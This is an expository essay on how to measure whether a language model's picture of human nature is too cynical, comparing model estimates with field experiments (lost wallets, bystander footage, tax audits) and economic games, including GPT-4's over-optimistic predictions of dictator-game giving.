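# Is a language model's view of human nature cynical? What to measure it against

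## What the charge of cynicism claims

Calling a language model cynical means saying that its answers portray people as worse than they are. People accused of cynicism often reply that they merely see clearly. George Bernard Shaw called cynicism a "power of accurate observation", and psychologists who study the trait still quote him. Nobody can refute this defence without measuring how people behave, so judging whether a model is cynical requires comparing its picture of people with the facts about them.

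### Language models and their picture of people

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers start with a very large collection of documents, such as books, news articles, computer code and web forums, and adjust the program until it predicts well how a document continues. They call this phase pre-training, and a model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues whatever kind of text it is given, such as a recipe or a quarrel. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat assistant. Developers run it on dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust it further to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues in *The persona selection model* that the user of a chat assistant is talking to a character, the Assistant, which the program simulates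 much as it simulated the people in its documents. Post-training refines that character. Anthropic is less sure that this explains everything an assistant does.

To predict text about people, a language model needs some picture of what people are like. The longer version of *The persona selection model* includes a short story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job. David has been after the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To produce this story, a model has to represent, in some form, what Linda knows and what David wants. But one story can't show whether the model's view of people is cynical. Even if David let Linda down in 700 of 1,000 continuations, that would measure how such stories go, which may not be how such colleagues behave.

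An elicited estimate is the number or rating a model gives when someone asks it about people. For example, a researcher might ask, "Of 100 adults in Britain who receive ten pounds too much in change, how many hand it back?" An assistant will usually reply with a number. A base model is not trained to answer questions, so the researcher writes a document in which the number would come next, such as a table of survey results with one empty cell, and reads the continuation. Both kinds of model compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, and researchers can use those probabilities instead of a single reply. Wu and Shi (2026) did this in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* with ratings of a whistleblower's motives. They averaged the digits from 1 to 6, weighting each by its probability, so a 50% probability each for 2 and 3 would give a rating of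 2.5.

It also matters whom the model is asked to answer as. Wu and Shi had the model reply as a series of invented respondents, matched to a human sample. This measures the model's prediction of what people would say about people, which is a reasonable aim, but if people judge each other too harshly, a perfect mimic will too. Some answers may also owe more to the questionnaire than to anything stable in the model, as *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues in its title. It is safest to define a model's "belief" about people narrowly, as whatever its answers still imply when the wording and format change.

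### Two beliefs under one name

Psychologists use the word "cynicism" more narrowly than most people do. In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) define it as a negative appraisal of human nature, the belief that people ultimately do everything, including good deeds, out of self-interest and will stop at little to serve it. *Toward a social psychology of cynicism* (2023) defines it by motive alone, as the attitude that people are primarily motivated by self-interest. In *Victims, Perpetrators, or Both?*, Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Vohs (2020) also include treacherous behaviour in their definition. The Stanford psychologist Jamil Zaki lists dishonesty alongside selfishness and greed in a Scientific American interview, *Can Hopeful Skepticism Replace Harmful Cynicism?*

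Most of these definitions combine a claim about what people do with a claim about why they do it. The questionnaires include both kinds of claim. On the eight-item Cynical Distrust Scale that Stavrova and Ehlebracht used, respondents rate how far they agree that most people would lie to get ahead and that most people make friends because friends are likely to be useful. One could, at least in principle, check the first statement by counting liars, but counting friendships would not show why people made them.

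Prevalence cynicism, as used here, is the belief that bad conduct is more common, or good conduct rarer, than it is. If 60 in 100 adults hand back extra change (an invented figure) and a model estimates 30, its estimate is cynical in this sense. Motive cynicism is the belief that people act from self-interest or malice more often than they do, even when they behave well. Suppose a nurse stays two hours past the end of her shift with a dying patient. A model that regularly attributes such acts to overtime pay or hope of promotion is cynical about motives if those are not the usual reasons.

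A model can predict people's conduct accurately and still be cynical about their motives. It might correctly predict that most households in a town will give to a flood appeal, and estimate the average gift to within a pound, yet attribute every gift to vanity, claiming that donors want their neighbours to see their names on the list. It would get full marks on a test that scored only its forecasts. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* notes that people may dismiss online displays of charity in a similar way, as virtue signalling. More giving would not count against the vanity explanation, since greater vanity could account for it. An experiment might provide evidence against it by testing whether people stop giving when their neighbours can't see the list. A model could also overestimate shoplifting threefold and attribute nearly all of it to hunger, which would be unfair to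 people's conduct but rather generous about their motives.

Unlike the charge against a model, the psychological definition of cynicism doesn't depend on whether the cynical belief is true. Someone who agrees that most people would lie to get ahead scores as a cynic on the scale whether or not most people would. This does little harm in a study of which people are cynical and how they fare, but an accusation of error has to establish what is true. In *The Cynic's Conundrum*, Hanson (2005) partly sides with the cynic. He grants that cynicism is clearly false as an extreme claim, such as that people care only about low motives, but he finds a lot of truth in it as a graded claim about the fraction of behaviour that low motives explain. One can accept that the graded claim is the one worth testing without sharing his estimate.

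### Tone, suspicion and the model's own behaviour

Tone is one of several things that sound like cynicism but are not the belief in question. Hanson separates cynical beliefs from a cynical mood, the sneering and complaining that dictionaries include in their definitions. Stavrova and Ehlebracht say that cynicism's "exclusively cognitive focus" is part of what distinguishes it from hostility. The distinction between belief and tone matters for a model because its tone is so easy to change. A model told to write like a weary detective may sound gloomier but leave its estimate for returned change at 60. A cheerful assistant may put the number at 30 and still describe it as good news.

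Distrusting a particular person, for example by offering only a small loan to someone described as unreliable, is different from holding a cynical view of people in general. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) reports decisions about particular described people, such as how much money to lend them or how many hours of babysitting to give them. In most of the settings, both models and human participants made more favourable decisions about people described as having greater competence and integrity.

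Even a model that advises refusing every loan need not have a cynical view of people. Suppose a lender gains 10 pounds on every 100-pound loan that is repaid and loses 100 pounds on every default. The lender breaks even only if 100 in 110 borrowers repay, or about 91 per cent. A model that correctly estimates repayment at 85 per cent should advise turning everyone down, because the losses from defaults would exceed the gains from repayments. Stavrova and Ehlebracht cite a similar argument about human distrust, error management theory, which holds that trusting a cheat has often been more harmful over human evolution than suspecting an honest person.

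Whether a model lies, shares or cheats when it has the chance is separate from how it expects people to behave. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) tests both. In one vignette, somebody who has baked a cake asks a person who knows about baking how it tasted. The prompt gives the model that person's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the model chooses among eight possible replies. In the original version it picks what the speaker would be most likely to say, which tests its picture of people. Other versions test the model's own behaviour by recasting the scene in the first or second person, so that the model is the agent or the assistant in it. An assistant might split a sum of money evenly every time and still predict that most people would keep it all. *‘Do Good, Expect the Worst’* makes the same distinction in humans, treating a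 person's social cynicism and helpfulness as separate variables, with empathy and trust as possible links between them.

### Reference values and signed errors

To show that a belief about people is too dark one needs a figure for how people are, and everyday experience is a poor source of it. Fradera (2011), in *Cynicism is bad for business*, describes why. Betrayed trust makes itself felt, whereas a person who suspiciously turns down an honest offer may never learn what the refusal cost. The measured figure for human conduct with which one compares a model's estimate is the reference value. The comparison is a subtraction:

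signed error = the model's estimate of good conduct − the reference value

A negative error means the estimate is too unfavourable to people, and a positive error means it is too favourable. In the invented example of people returning change, the error is 30 − 60, or −30 points. For a bad act, the calculation uses the share of people who don't commit it. If a model's estimate is that 25 people in 100 cheat and 20 actually do, the estimate for honesty is 75, the true figure is 80, and the error is −5 points.

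Psychologists have long made this sort of comparison with human judges. *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (Lyu, Ho and colleagues, 2021) compared people's estimates of others' intentions with the intentions people actually reported, using data from about 800 participants in the United States and as many in Britain. The participants overestimated how much payment would affect willingness to give blood. Because the study measured stated intentions rather than actual donations, it establishes an error about what others say they would do.

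A bare statement like "people are dishonest" has no reference value. Researchers can measure a base rate, which is how common an act or trait is in a stated population, situation and period. The rate can change with any of these three.

A claim about how people behave needs to specify the population, act, situation and period. The population matters because the same answer can be accurate about one country and unfairly harsh about another. Stavrova and Ehlebracht's last study drew on a survey of about 200,000 adults in 30 countries, and used control of corruption and the rule of law to gauge how far a cynical view was warranted in each. More competent respondents tended to endorse cynicism only where it was warranted. The act matters because "cheating" covers both a rounded-up mileage claim and a forged will, and the situation because a shopper may behave differently when others in the queue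 are watching. The period matters too, since a burglary rate from 1990 is the wrong reference for an estimate about 2025. A question that asks only about "people" leaves the model to assume all four. If its answer fits present-day Americans and the reference comes from Danes thirty years ago, the difference between them may have nothing to do with cynicism.

Reference values are uncertain too. If researchers watched 200 people and 120 of them returned the change, the 60 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 7 points either way from sampling alone, at the usual 95 per cent level. An estimate of 55 per cent falls within that margin, so it can't be called wrong on this evidence. A larger sample would narrow the margin but wouldn't correct for an unrepresentative shop.

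One estimate that was clearly too low would not settle the matter either. A model that knew little about people, and had no bias in either direction, would still underestimate them about half the time. Zaki says human assumptions are "systematically wrong in one direction", and a test of a model has to establish the direction of its errors over many items. If each estimate were as likely to be too high as too low, 18 or more out of 20 independent estimates would be too low only about twice in 10,000 tests. Independence is hard to achieve, though, since twenty questions about tax fraud may all depend on one bad survey.

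The choice of items can also make a model look cynical when it isn't. Suppose a model pulls every estimate towards the middle, answering 75 where 90 people in 100 behave well and 25 where only 10 do. It underestimates good behaviour by 15 in the first case and overestimates it by 15 in the second. A test made up entirely of good acts that most people perform would show only the underestimates. The items therefore also have to include good acts that few people perform.

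The test must also be able to detect a view that is too rosy. The Cynical Distrust Scale can't do this, because a model that rejected all eight statements would get the least cynical score possible, and one that thought every stranger was a saint would get the same score. A signed error can show it, because the error is positive when the view is too rosy. Fradera calls cynicism "as unhelpful a bias as naivety", and for practical purposes that seems right, because a shopkeeper who is told that 95 customers in 100 will return extra change, when fewer will, is also badly advised. Models may be too rosy in some cases. Wu and Shi found that models credited a doctor who reported a colleague's fraud with kinder motives than human raters did, though their main model credited a doctor who kept silent with less concern for others. They compared the models with human opinion, so a model kinder than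 the raters could still be right about the doctor who reported the fraud, if the raters were too harsh on him, as Lyu and colleagues' participants were on blood donors.

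## Field experiments and direct observation of conduct

People's opinions of one another can be too harsh or too kind, so it is better, where possible, to base a reference value on what people do. Most experiments on honesty take place in laboratories, where participants know they are being watched and may behave better than usual. In a field experiment, researchers stage an everyday event, such as the discovery of a lost wallet, and record how people respond without telling them they are in a study. Street cameras and tax audits provide similar records of events that nobody staged.

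### Lost wallets in 40 countries

In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues report what happened after their assistants handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries, roughly 400 per country. The assistants went to places with a public counter: banks, post offices, hotels, cultural venues such as museums, and public offices such as police stations. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet on the street around the corner, asked an employee to take care of it, and hurried out.

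Each wallet was a transparent card case, so the employee could see its contents. It held a key, a grocery list and three business cards with a man's name and email address. The researchers decided at random which wallets would also hold the equivalent of 13.45 US dollars in local currency. They counted a wallet as reported if somebody emailed the owner within 100 days.

Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. Reporting rose with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and it did not fall by a statistically significant amount in any country. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried 94.15 dollars, in case the smaller sum was too little to tempt anyone. Across those three countries, employees reported 46 per cent of the wallets with no money, 61 per cent of those with the smaller sum and 72 per cent of those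 with the larger one. If people simply weighed the gain from keeping a wallet against the trouble of returning it, the rate should have fallen as the sum increased.

Cohn and colleagues checked several less flattering explanations that would also fit a rising rate. One was fear of punishment, but the effect of money did not depend on whether security cameras or other people were in the room, or on how strict an American state's lost-property law was. Employees might also have sent the email and kept the cash, but when the researchers collected a subset of the reported wallets, more than 98 per cent of the money was still there. Another explanation was hope of a reward, but people in surveys did not expect a bigger reward for returning a wallet with more money in it.

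The researchers' own explanation combines concern for the owner with theft aversion, a reluctance to see oneself as a thief. The evidence for concern is better. In the same three countries, they also handed in some wallets with money but no key. A key is valuable to its owner and useless to anyone else, and employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet that had one, which is good evidence that some of them cared about the owner. The evidence for theft aversion comes from a survey, in which respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held. This fits the pattern, but the respondents were judging an imaginary wallet.

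### What the forecasters got wrong

Cohn and colleagues asked 299 members of the public to predict the reporting rates in the United States, and offered a cash bonus for the most accurate predictions. They put the same questions to 279 leading academic economists. Among the public, 64 per cent predicted that reporting would fall as the money increased, and only 18 per cent predicted that it would rise. The economists did somewhat better, with 49 per cent predicting a fall and 29 per cent a rise.

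Signed errors can be calculated from the average forecasts, but the comparison is imperfect because the rates in the second column pool three countries, while the forecasters were predicting for one.

| Money in the wallet | Reported, three countries (%) | Public's forecast (%) | Public's error | Economists' forecast (%) | Economists' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 73 | +27 | 69 | +23 |
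| $13.45 | 61 | 65 | +4 | 69 | +8 |
| $94.15 | 72 | 55 | −17 | 66 | −6 |

Poland ranked near the top of the 40 countries and the United States in the middle, according to the South China Morning Post. The pooled rates are therefore probably a little high for Americans. If so, the true errors are somewhat more positive than these, and the economists' −6 may not be an error at all.

Cohn summed up the forecasts in a University of Zurich press release, saying, "We mistakenly assume that our fellow human beings are selfish." The table supports only part of that. The forecasters were too cynical about the effect of money, wrongly expecting people to be less likely to try to return a wallet the more money it held. But they were, on average, far too optimistic about the wallet with no money in it. Perhaps they underestimated how easily a busy receptionist puts off writing to a stranger about a lost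 key.

The same could happen with a model. It might look cynical if asked only about the wallet with 94 dollars and naive if asked only about the empty one. Asking for all three rates and checking whether they rise or fall as the amount of money increases would be more informative. But this experiment was widely reported, so a model may have read the results, and reciting them wouldn't show what it expects of people in general. Researchers would do better to use a sum of money or a lost object that no published study has tried.

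### Employees at a counter

The people in this experiment were at work when a stranger gave them somebody else's property. Scientific American pointed out that the study doesn't show what passers-by do with wallets they find on the street. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, suggests that the assistant who handed over the wallet may have set an example. He appeared to have found money and chosen not to keep it, whereas the finders in an earlier study, from 1948, were alone. If his example had an effect, 51 per cent may be too high for people who find a wallet alone. But a passer-by can't assume that a colleague will deal with the wallet, which could make the rate higher.

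Reporting rates varied far more between countries than between amounts of money. Country averages ranged from 14 to 76 per cent, and much of the difference remained after Cohn and colleagues adjusted for national income. If a model is asked how many "people" would report such a wallet and answers 45 per cent, its signed error is −31 points for the country with the highest rate and +31 points for the country with the lowest.

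Such counts are also useful for checking cheaper measures. In *What do cross-country surveys tell us about social capital?*, Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues (2025) examine whether the survey questions economists commonly use predict honest behaviour in the real world.

### Whether an email is the right thing to count

Switzerland ranked first and China last, and China's low figure started a dispute about the measure. Someone who put a lost wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to come back scored the same as a thief. The researchers had already met a similar problem in Japan. *China Derangement Syndrome*, in the opinion magazine Aporia, quotes their explanation that people in the Japanese pilot tests took the wallets to a nearby police booth instead of contacting the owner. This made it almost impossible to tell which wallet had come from where, so the researchers left Japan out.

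Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 496 wallets in ten Chinese cities, and also measured whether the wallets could be recovered. Only 27.4 per cent of the owners received an email, much as before, but the team recovered 77.8 per cent of the wallets, according to the Chinese portal NetEase in *中国人诚信度排名垫底?* ("Do Chinese people rank last for honesty?"). So at least half of all the wallets were kept safe by people who had not emailed the owner.

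A model that put Chinese honesty at 50 per cent would be about 23 points too favourable if the reference value is the email rate, and about 28 points too unfavourable if it is the recovery rate. But other countries' recovery rates might also be higher than their email rates. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024) observed that people are more likely to return a wallet when somebody comes and asks for it, and that this is probably true everywhere. Without recovery rates from the other 39 countries, nobody can say whether China would move up the ranking.

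Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn, three of the original authors, replied in the journal and set out their calculations in a supplement. The supplement, *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*, defends the email as a sign of honesty. Wallets came back with nothing missing in 88 per cent of cases where the recipient had emailed and in 64 per cent where the recipient had not. Among recovered wallets that had held money, some of it was missing in 5 per cent of the first group and 13 per cent of the second, a difference that could be chance. Sending an email is therefore some evidence of honesty. But nearly two thirds of the people who sent no email also gave the wallet back intact, which is hard to square with treating the absence of an email as dishonesty.

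The original authors have the stronger argument on two other points. Yang and colleagues confirmed that people were more likely to email the owner if the wallet contained money, but they also found that wallets with money came back complete less often. Tannenbaum and colleagues reply that this comparison is lopsided, because a wallet without money can't have money missing from it. They simulated the experiment 10,000 times on the assumption that money made no difference to how people behaved, and still found a statistically significant difference in 41 per cent of the simulations, when 5 per cent would be normal.

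The other point is Yang and colleagues' explanation for the gap between emails and recoveries. They proposed that people in collectivist cultures, which put the group before the individual, tend to look after a wallet where people elsewhere would contact the owner. As a rough measure of collectivism, they used the share of a province's farmland planted with rice, a crop thought to foster interdependence, and they reported that wallets were safer where the share was higher. But their regression also had a separate term for each city. Since each city has only one value for rice, the city terms already account for everything the rice figure could explain, and the rice coefficient can take almost any value. Changing which city served as the baseline moved it from +0.456 to −1.989. With the city terms removed, it was 0.097, too small to distinguish from zero, and none of the 4,400 variants that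 Tannenbaum and colleagues tried produced a significant result.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Tannenbaum et al.*, objected that their study had measured collectivism by province, not by city, and was too small to rule out a real association. Gelman considers the first objection mistaken, because a provincial figure is the same for everyone in a city. He accepts the second, but thinks a study with so little power should not have claimed to "reveal" a cultural explanation. The 77.8 per cent figure therefore stands, but its cause is unknown. FORRT's entry on *Civic honesty around the globe*, part of an atlas of replications, lists the Chinese study as the only replication on record and describes its outcome as mixed. Later work has continued to look at China separately. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms*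 is mainly about ways to encourage honest behaviour there.

### Bystanders on camera

Returning a wallet is a small favour to an absent stranger. Stepping into a fight is riskier. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?* (2020), examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and South Africa. In about nine out of ten, at least one bystander did something to help, and usually several did. This contradicts the common belief, which psychology textbooks have helped to spread, that onlookers do nothing. The rate was similar in all three countries, although people feel much less safe in public in some of them than in others.

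This is a fact about conflicts, and it is easy to misread as one about individuals. Suppose that ten people are watching and that each has a 20 per cent chance of stepping in, whatever the others do. (Both numbers are invented.) The chance that somebody does is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 0.89

or about nine in ten, even though eight of the ten bystanders, on average, just watch. With twenty people watching, each would need only an 11 per cent chance to give the same result. So the older finding that an individual is less likely to help when others are present can be true while the victim is no worse off in a crowd. Philpot and colleagues in fact found that somebody was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were there. Real bystanders also influence one another, which the formula ignores.

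In this example, the question "How often do bystanders help?" could therefore have two correct answers, 20 per cent and 89 per cent. If a model answers 20 per cent and the researcher compares that with the camera study's 89 per cent, the model will appear to underestimate helping by about 70 points, entirely because of the question's wording.

How much help the victims received is less certain. According to PsyPost, the researchers acknowledge that they counted gestures as slight as a calming touch, which some people would not call intervening. The footage also came from inner-city areas with many bars and nightclubs, where some bystanders may have been drinking and may have judged the danger differently. The footage is evidence against the belief that onlookers stand idly by, but because every recording shows a conflict, it can't be used to estimate how often people quarrel or to test the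 belief that they are quick to fight.

### Tax audits and opportunity

Tax authorities normally audit returns that look suspicious, so the results exaggerate how many people cheat. Random audits avoid this problem. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven and colleagues (2011) studied a sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers and randomly selected half of them for a thorough audit.

In Denmark, employers and banks tell the tax authority directly what they have paid a person. Auditors found almost no evasion on this income, but a good deal on income that only the taxpayer reports, such as the takings of a small business. Third parties report most Danish income, so overall evasion was modest. The following year, researchers sent some taxpayers a letter warning of a possible audit. The letter led people to declare more self-reported income, but didn't change how much they declared of the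 income that third parties had already reported.

This gap reflects the different chances of getting away with hiding each kind of income. Differences in honesty between Danes would not easily explain it, because both kinds can appear on the same person's return. A carpenter may report wages accurately but leave out a cash job. A base rate for tax evasion therefore depends on the kind of income and the reporting system as much as on the country. Suppose third parties report 95 per cent of a country's income, and people hide 1 per cent of that and 40 per cent of the rest. They then hide about 3 per cent of all income. A model's estimate of 3 per cent would be right for the country as a whole, but far too low for cash earnings and slightly too high for wages.

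The Danish result might suggest that people are only as honest as they have to be, which is roughly the cynical view, but the wallet experiment is evidence against it. Employees could easily have kept the money, yet they were more likely to write to the owner when the wallet held more. The situation mattered a great deal in both experiments, but a simple calculation of gain and risk predicts only the Danish result. Part of the reason may be that keeping a wallet harms an identifiable person, unlike underpaying tax. This is only a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways.

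### Conduct beyond the reach of field studies

Even a thorough auditor misses some cash that left no trace, so the measured rate of evasion on self-reported income is probably too low. Cameras likewise record a scuffle outside a bar but miss what goes on in the flat upstairs. Where people hide their bad conduct well, a field study will make them look better than they are, and a model's accurate estimate would seem cynical beside the study's results.

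Researchers can stage only acts that do little damage. They may lose a wallet on purpose, but they may not give somebody the chance to beat a child or defraud a pensioner. Serious harm is also too rare for this method. If one person in 10,000 committed a serious assault in a given year, a study that followed 17,303 people, one for each wallet, would on average find fewer than two who did so. The method also misses much ordinary good conduct, such as sitting up with a sick friend or keeping a secret, because nobody has staged such acts on that scale and it is not obvious how anyone could.

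## Economic games and cheating tasks

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these limits. Researchers can offer thousands of people in many countries the same choice, then change one rule and see what difference it makes. The choices are artificial, however. Economists have built up large collections of results from repeating two of these experiments, one about giving money away and one about lying for money.

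### Sharing a sum of money

In the dictator game, one participant, the "dictator", receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another participant, who has no say. In one American version, the dictator gets an envelope with ten one-dollar bills, keeps as many as he or she likes and leaves the rest for an anonymous stranger. Someone who cared only about money would keep all ten.

Most people in dictator games give something. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled 616 experiments and found that dictators gave 28.3 per cent of the sum on average, according to *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024). Capraro and colleagues assembled a smaller collection to test language models against, and dictators in its 94 standard games gave an average of 30.6 per cent.

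Few dictators give 30 per cent. In the 41 experiments for which Capraro and colleagues had the full distribution of choices, 34.7 per cent of dictators gave nothing, 25.9 per cent gave exactly half and 8.5 per cent gave everything. Giving nothing was the most common single choice, but nearly two thirds gave something. Either fact could be the answer to "What do people usually do?", so it is better to ask a model for the whole distribution.

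### Lying about a die roll

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi introduced the die-roll task in 2013. Each participant rolls a die in private and reports the result, and the researcher pays more for a higher number. The researcher can't tell which participants lied but can detect lying in the group's reports, because if everyone were honest, each number would come up about one time in six. If 600 people report 200 sixes instead of about 100, many of the sixes are false.

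Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Some used coins or other random draws, so they put all the reports on one scale:

standardised report = (payment − honest average) ÷ (highest payment − honest average)

A truthful group scores about 0, and a group where everyone claims the top prize scores 1. If a die pays one dollar per spot, the honest average is $3.50, and a reported five scores (5 − 3.5) ÷ (6 − 3.5) = 0.6. When the payment is below the honest average, the divisor is the honest average minus the lowest payment.

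The average standardised report across all the studies was 0.234. With the one-dollar die, that would mean average payments of a little under 4.10 dollars, compared with 3.50 for honest reporting and 6 for always reporting the maximum. People gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The size of the stakes made little difference. The most a participant could gain ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, and an extra dollar changed the standardised report by at most 0.005. Some liars also seem to have reported less than the maximum, because in almost all the six-outcome experiments participants reported the second-highest outcome more than one time in six.

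These figures show how much money people passed up, but not how many of them lied. In a coin-toss task, we can roughly estimate that number if we assume nobody lies to earn less. Suppose heads pays, tails doesn't, and 62 people in 100 report heads. About 50 would have tossed heads, so about 12 lied. That is 12 per cent of everyone, but 24 per cent of those who tossed tails and could gain by lying. If a model estimates that 24 per cent of people lie in this task, it is right if the question was about people who tossed tails, but its estimate is twice as high as it should be if the question was about everyone.

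*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) analysed 565 experiments that used four kinds of task: die rolls, coin flips, the matrix task and sender–receiver games. In the matrix task, people solve puzzles, mark their own answers and report a score that nobody can check. In sender–receiver games, one player knows a fact and may mislead another about it. About the same share of people lied in the die-roll and matrix tasks, but those who lied about a die roll lied by considerably more. The paper also found substantial evidence of publication bias, meaning that studies with some results were more likely to be published than others, so the pooled averages may be off by an unknown amount.

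### How the rules change the result

Any estimate of how likely people are to be dishonest must consider the temptations they face, Hertwig says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*. Abeler and colleagues demonstrated this in experiments where participants drew from an urn that held a high-paying and a low-paying outcome. When the researchers raised the chance of drawing the high-paying outcome from 10 to 60 per cent, the share of people who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points, perhaps because a claim to have won is less suspicious when most people win. Participants also exaggerated less when a computer recorded the draw and the researchers could look it up.

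Generosity depends even more on the rules. In the standard dictator game, the worst a dictator can do is give nothing. List (2007) and Bardsley (2008), among others, also let dictators take money the recipient already had. In Bardsley's British experiments, dictators gave 29.7 per cent on average when they could only give. When they could also take, the average was −17.6 per cent, meaning they took more than they gave. Engel's analysis had found no statistically significant effect of a taking option. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) repeated his analysis in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* and confirmed his other results, but found that the option significantly reduced giving.

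In the standard dictator game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice available. In a game where dictators can also take the recipient's money, and many do, a dictator who neither gives nor takes is being fairly considerate. So there is no single reference value for how much of a windfall people share with a stranger. If a model estimates 10 per cent, its signed error is about −20 points against Bardsley's standard game and about +28 points against his game with taking.

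Even changing a verb in the instructions can change how people play. Capraro and Vanzo (2019) gave Americans an all-or-nothing version of the dictator game and described the options in six ways, keeping the money at stake the same. When the generous option was called "boost", 5 per cent chose it. When the selfish option was called "steal", about 29 per cent chose the generous one. A researcher who paraphrases the instructions for a model could therefore change the correct answer without noticing.

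### Outside the laboratory and across countries

Economic games are more useful for judging a model's view of people in general if behaviour in the games predicts behaviour outside them. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez had participants play several games, including the dictator game, and put them in everyday situations where they could help somebody or give to charity. Behaviour in the games poorly explained both what participants did in those situations and their past social behaviour.

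Cheating tasks have a better record of predicting behaviour outside the laboratory. Abeler and colleagues cite half a dozen studies in which people who cheated in a die-roll or coin-flip task were also more likely to cheat elsewhere. But these correlations show which people cheat more, and a reference value has to show how much people cheat. If everyone cheated on expenses half as much as on die rolls, the correlation would be perfect, but the laboratory figure would still be twice the figure for expenses. The 28.3 per cent is therefore a good reference for questions about dictator games but a poor one for how generous people are.

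Countries differ less in the die-roll task than they did with lost wallets. Abeler and colleagues found reporting quite stable across their 47 countries. Their main regression explained 37 per cent of the variation in reports, and adding a separate term for each country raised that only to about 46 per cent. A model would therefore be right to predict large national differences for lost wallets, but largely wrong to predict them for die rolls.

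In dictator games, national differences are hard to distinguish from differences in procedure. In Capraro and colleagues' collection, people gave 19 per cent on average in one American experiment and 50 per cent in another. An average from a single study in Spain or Finland is therefore weak evidence about Spaniards or Finns in general.

### What GPT-4 expected of dictators

Capraro and colleagues gave chatbots the instructions from 108 dictator-game experiments in 12 countries. In 94 of them, dictators could give any amount. In 8, they could also take from the recipient, and in 6 they had to give everything or nothing. For each experiment, the researchers asked the chatbot to imagine 1,000 people living in that country and estimate how many would make each choice.

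The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Bard and Bing often misunderstood the task, made things up or kept repeating the same mistakes. GPT-4 did the task well enough to be compared with people, and it overestimated their generosity. In the standard games, its predictions averaged 42.4 per cent, while people gave 30.6 per cent, a signed error of about +12 points. Its predictions were too high in 74 of the 94 experiments.

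GPT-4 correctly predicted that choices would cluster at nothing, half and everything, but it got the sizes of the clusters wrong:

| Dictator's choice | People (%) | GPT-4's prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives nothing | 34.7 | 22.3 |
| Gives half | 25.9 | 15.7 |
| Gives everything | 8.5 | 21.6 |

GPT-4 predicted that two and a half times as many people would give everything away as actually did. That error alone raises its average prediction by about 13 points. It also predicted too few equal splits, which lowers the average by about 5 points.

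Some of the shortfall in equal splits may come from how the researchers coded the replies. GPT-4 often answered in ranges, and they spread each range evenly over the amounts it covered. For a Finnish game with 16 euros, GPT-4 put 250 of the 1,000 people at 5 to 9 euros, with a comment that some might give about half. In the coded data, only about 6 per cent gave half. The results were similar when the researchers left out the 11 games that were hardest to convert. The replies may also have been inconsistent. The two that the draft gives in full each put just 50 people in 1,000 at giving everything, so other replies must have put far more there.

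The errors were larger when dictators could also take. Across the eight games of this type, people took, with an average of −16.7 per cent, while GPT-4 predicted that they would give 17.6 per cent. Several of the studies had also run a standard game, which makes it possible to compare the two sets of rules, as in these four:

| Country | Rules | People gave (%) | GPT-4's prediction (%) | Signed error |
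|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Giving only | 29.7 | 40.0 | +10.3 |
| Britain | Taking allowed | −17.6 | 17.1 | +34.7 |
| Denmark | Giving only | 29.0 | 43.1 | +14.1 |
| Denmark | Taking allowed | −21.3 | 16.8 | +38.1 |
| United States | Giving only | 28.6 | 37.4 | +8.8 |
| United States | Taking allowed | −2.7 | 9.9 | +12.6 |
| Turkey | Giving only | 35.6 | 32.7 | −2.9 |
| Turkey | Taking allowed | −11.6 | 30.0 | +41.6 |

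GPT-4 correctly predicted that a taking option would make people less generous, but it underestimated the drop in all four countries. In the all-or-nothing games, it correctly predicted that the word "steal" would produce the most generosity, but it predicted that 55 per cent of people would be generous, when the actual figure was about 29 per cent. For "boost", it predicted 37 per cent, and the actual figure was 5 per cent.

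The researchers call this an over-optimistic view of human altruism. They suggest it may come from the training text or from post-training that favours agreeable answers, but they cannot tell which. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would help distinguish the two explanations.

A lack of information about the game could produce part of the same error. A model with no such information might spread the 1,000 people evenly between giving nothing and giving everything, for an average of 50 per cent. GPT-4's prediction of 42.4 per cent lies between that and the true average. For five of the six verbs in the all-or-nothing games, its prediction also lay between the observed share and 50 per cent. In a Dutch experiment where people were generous, dictators gave 43.2 per cent and GPT-4 predicted slightly less, 40.3. Its biggest overestimates tended to be in experiments where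 people gave little, such as a Spanish one in which they gave 12 per cent and it predicted 52.5.

GPT-4's predictions for the games with taking are harder to explain this way. If dictators could take about as much as they could give, an even spread would average around zero, and the predictions were well above that. So they are probably somewhat optimistic, but measuring how much would require more games in which people usually give over half.

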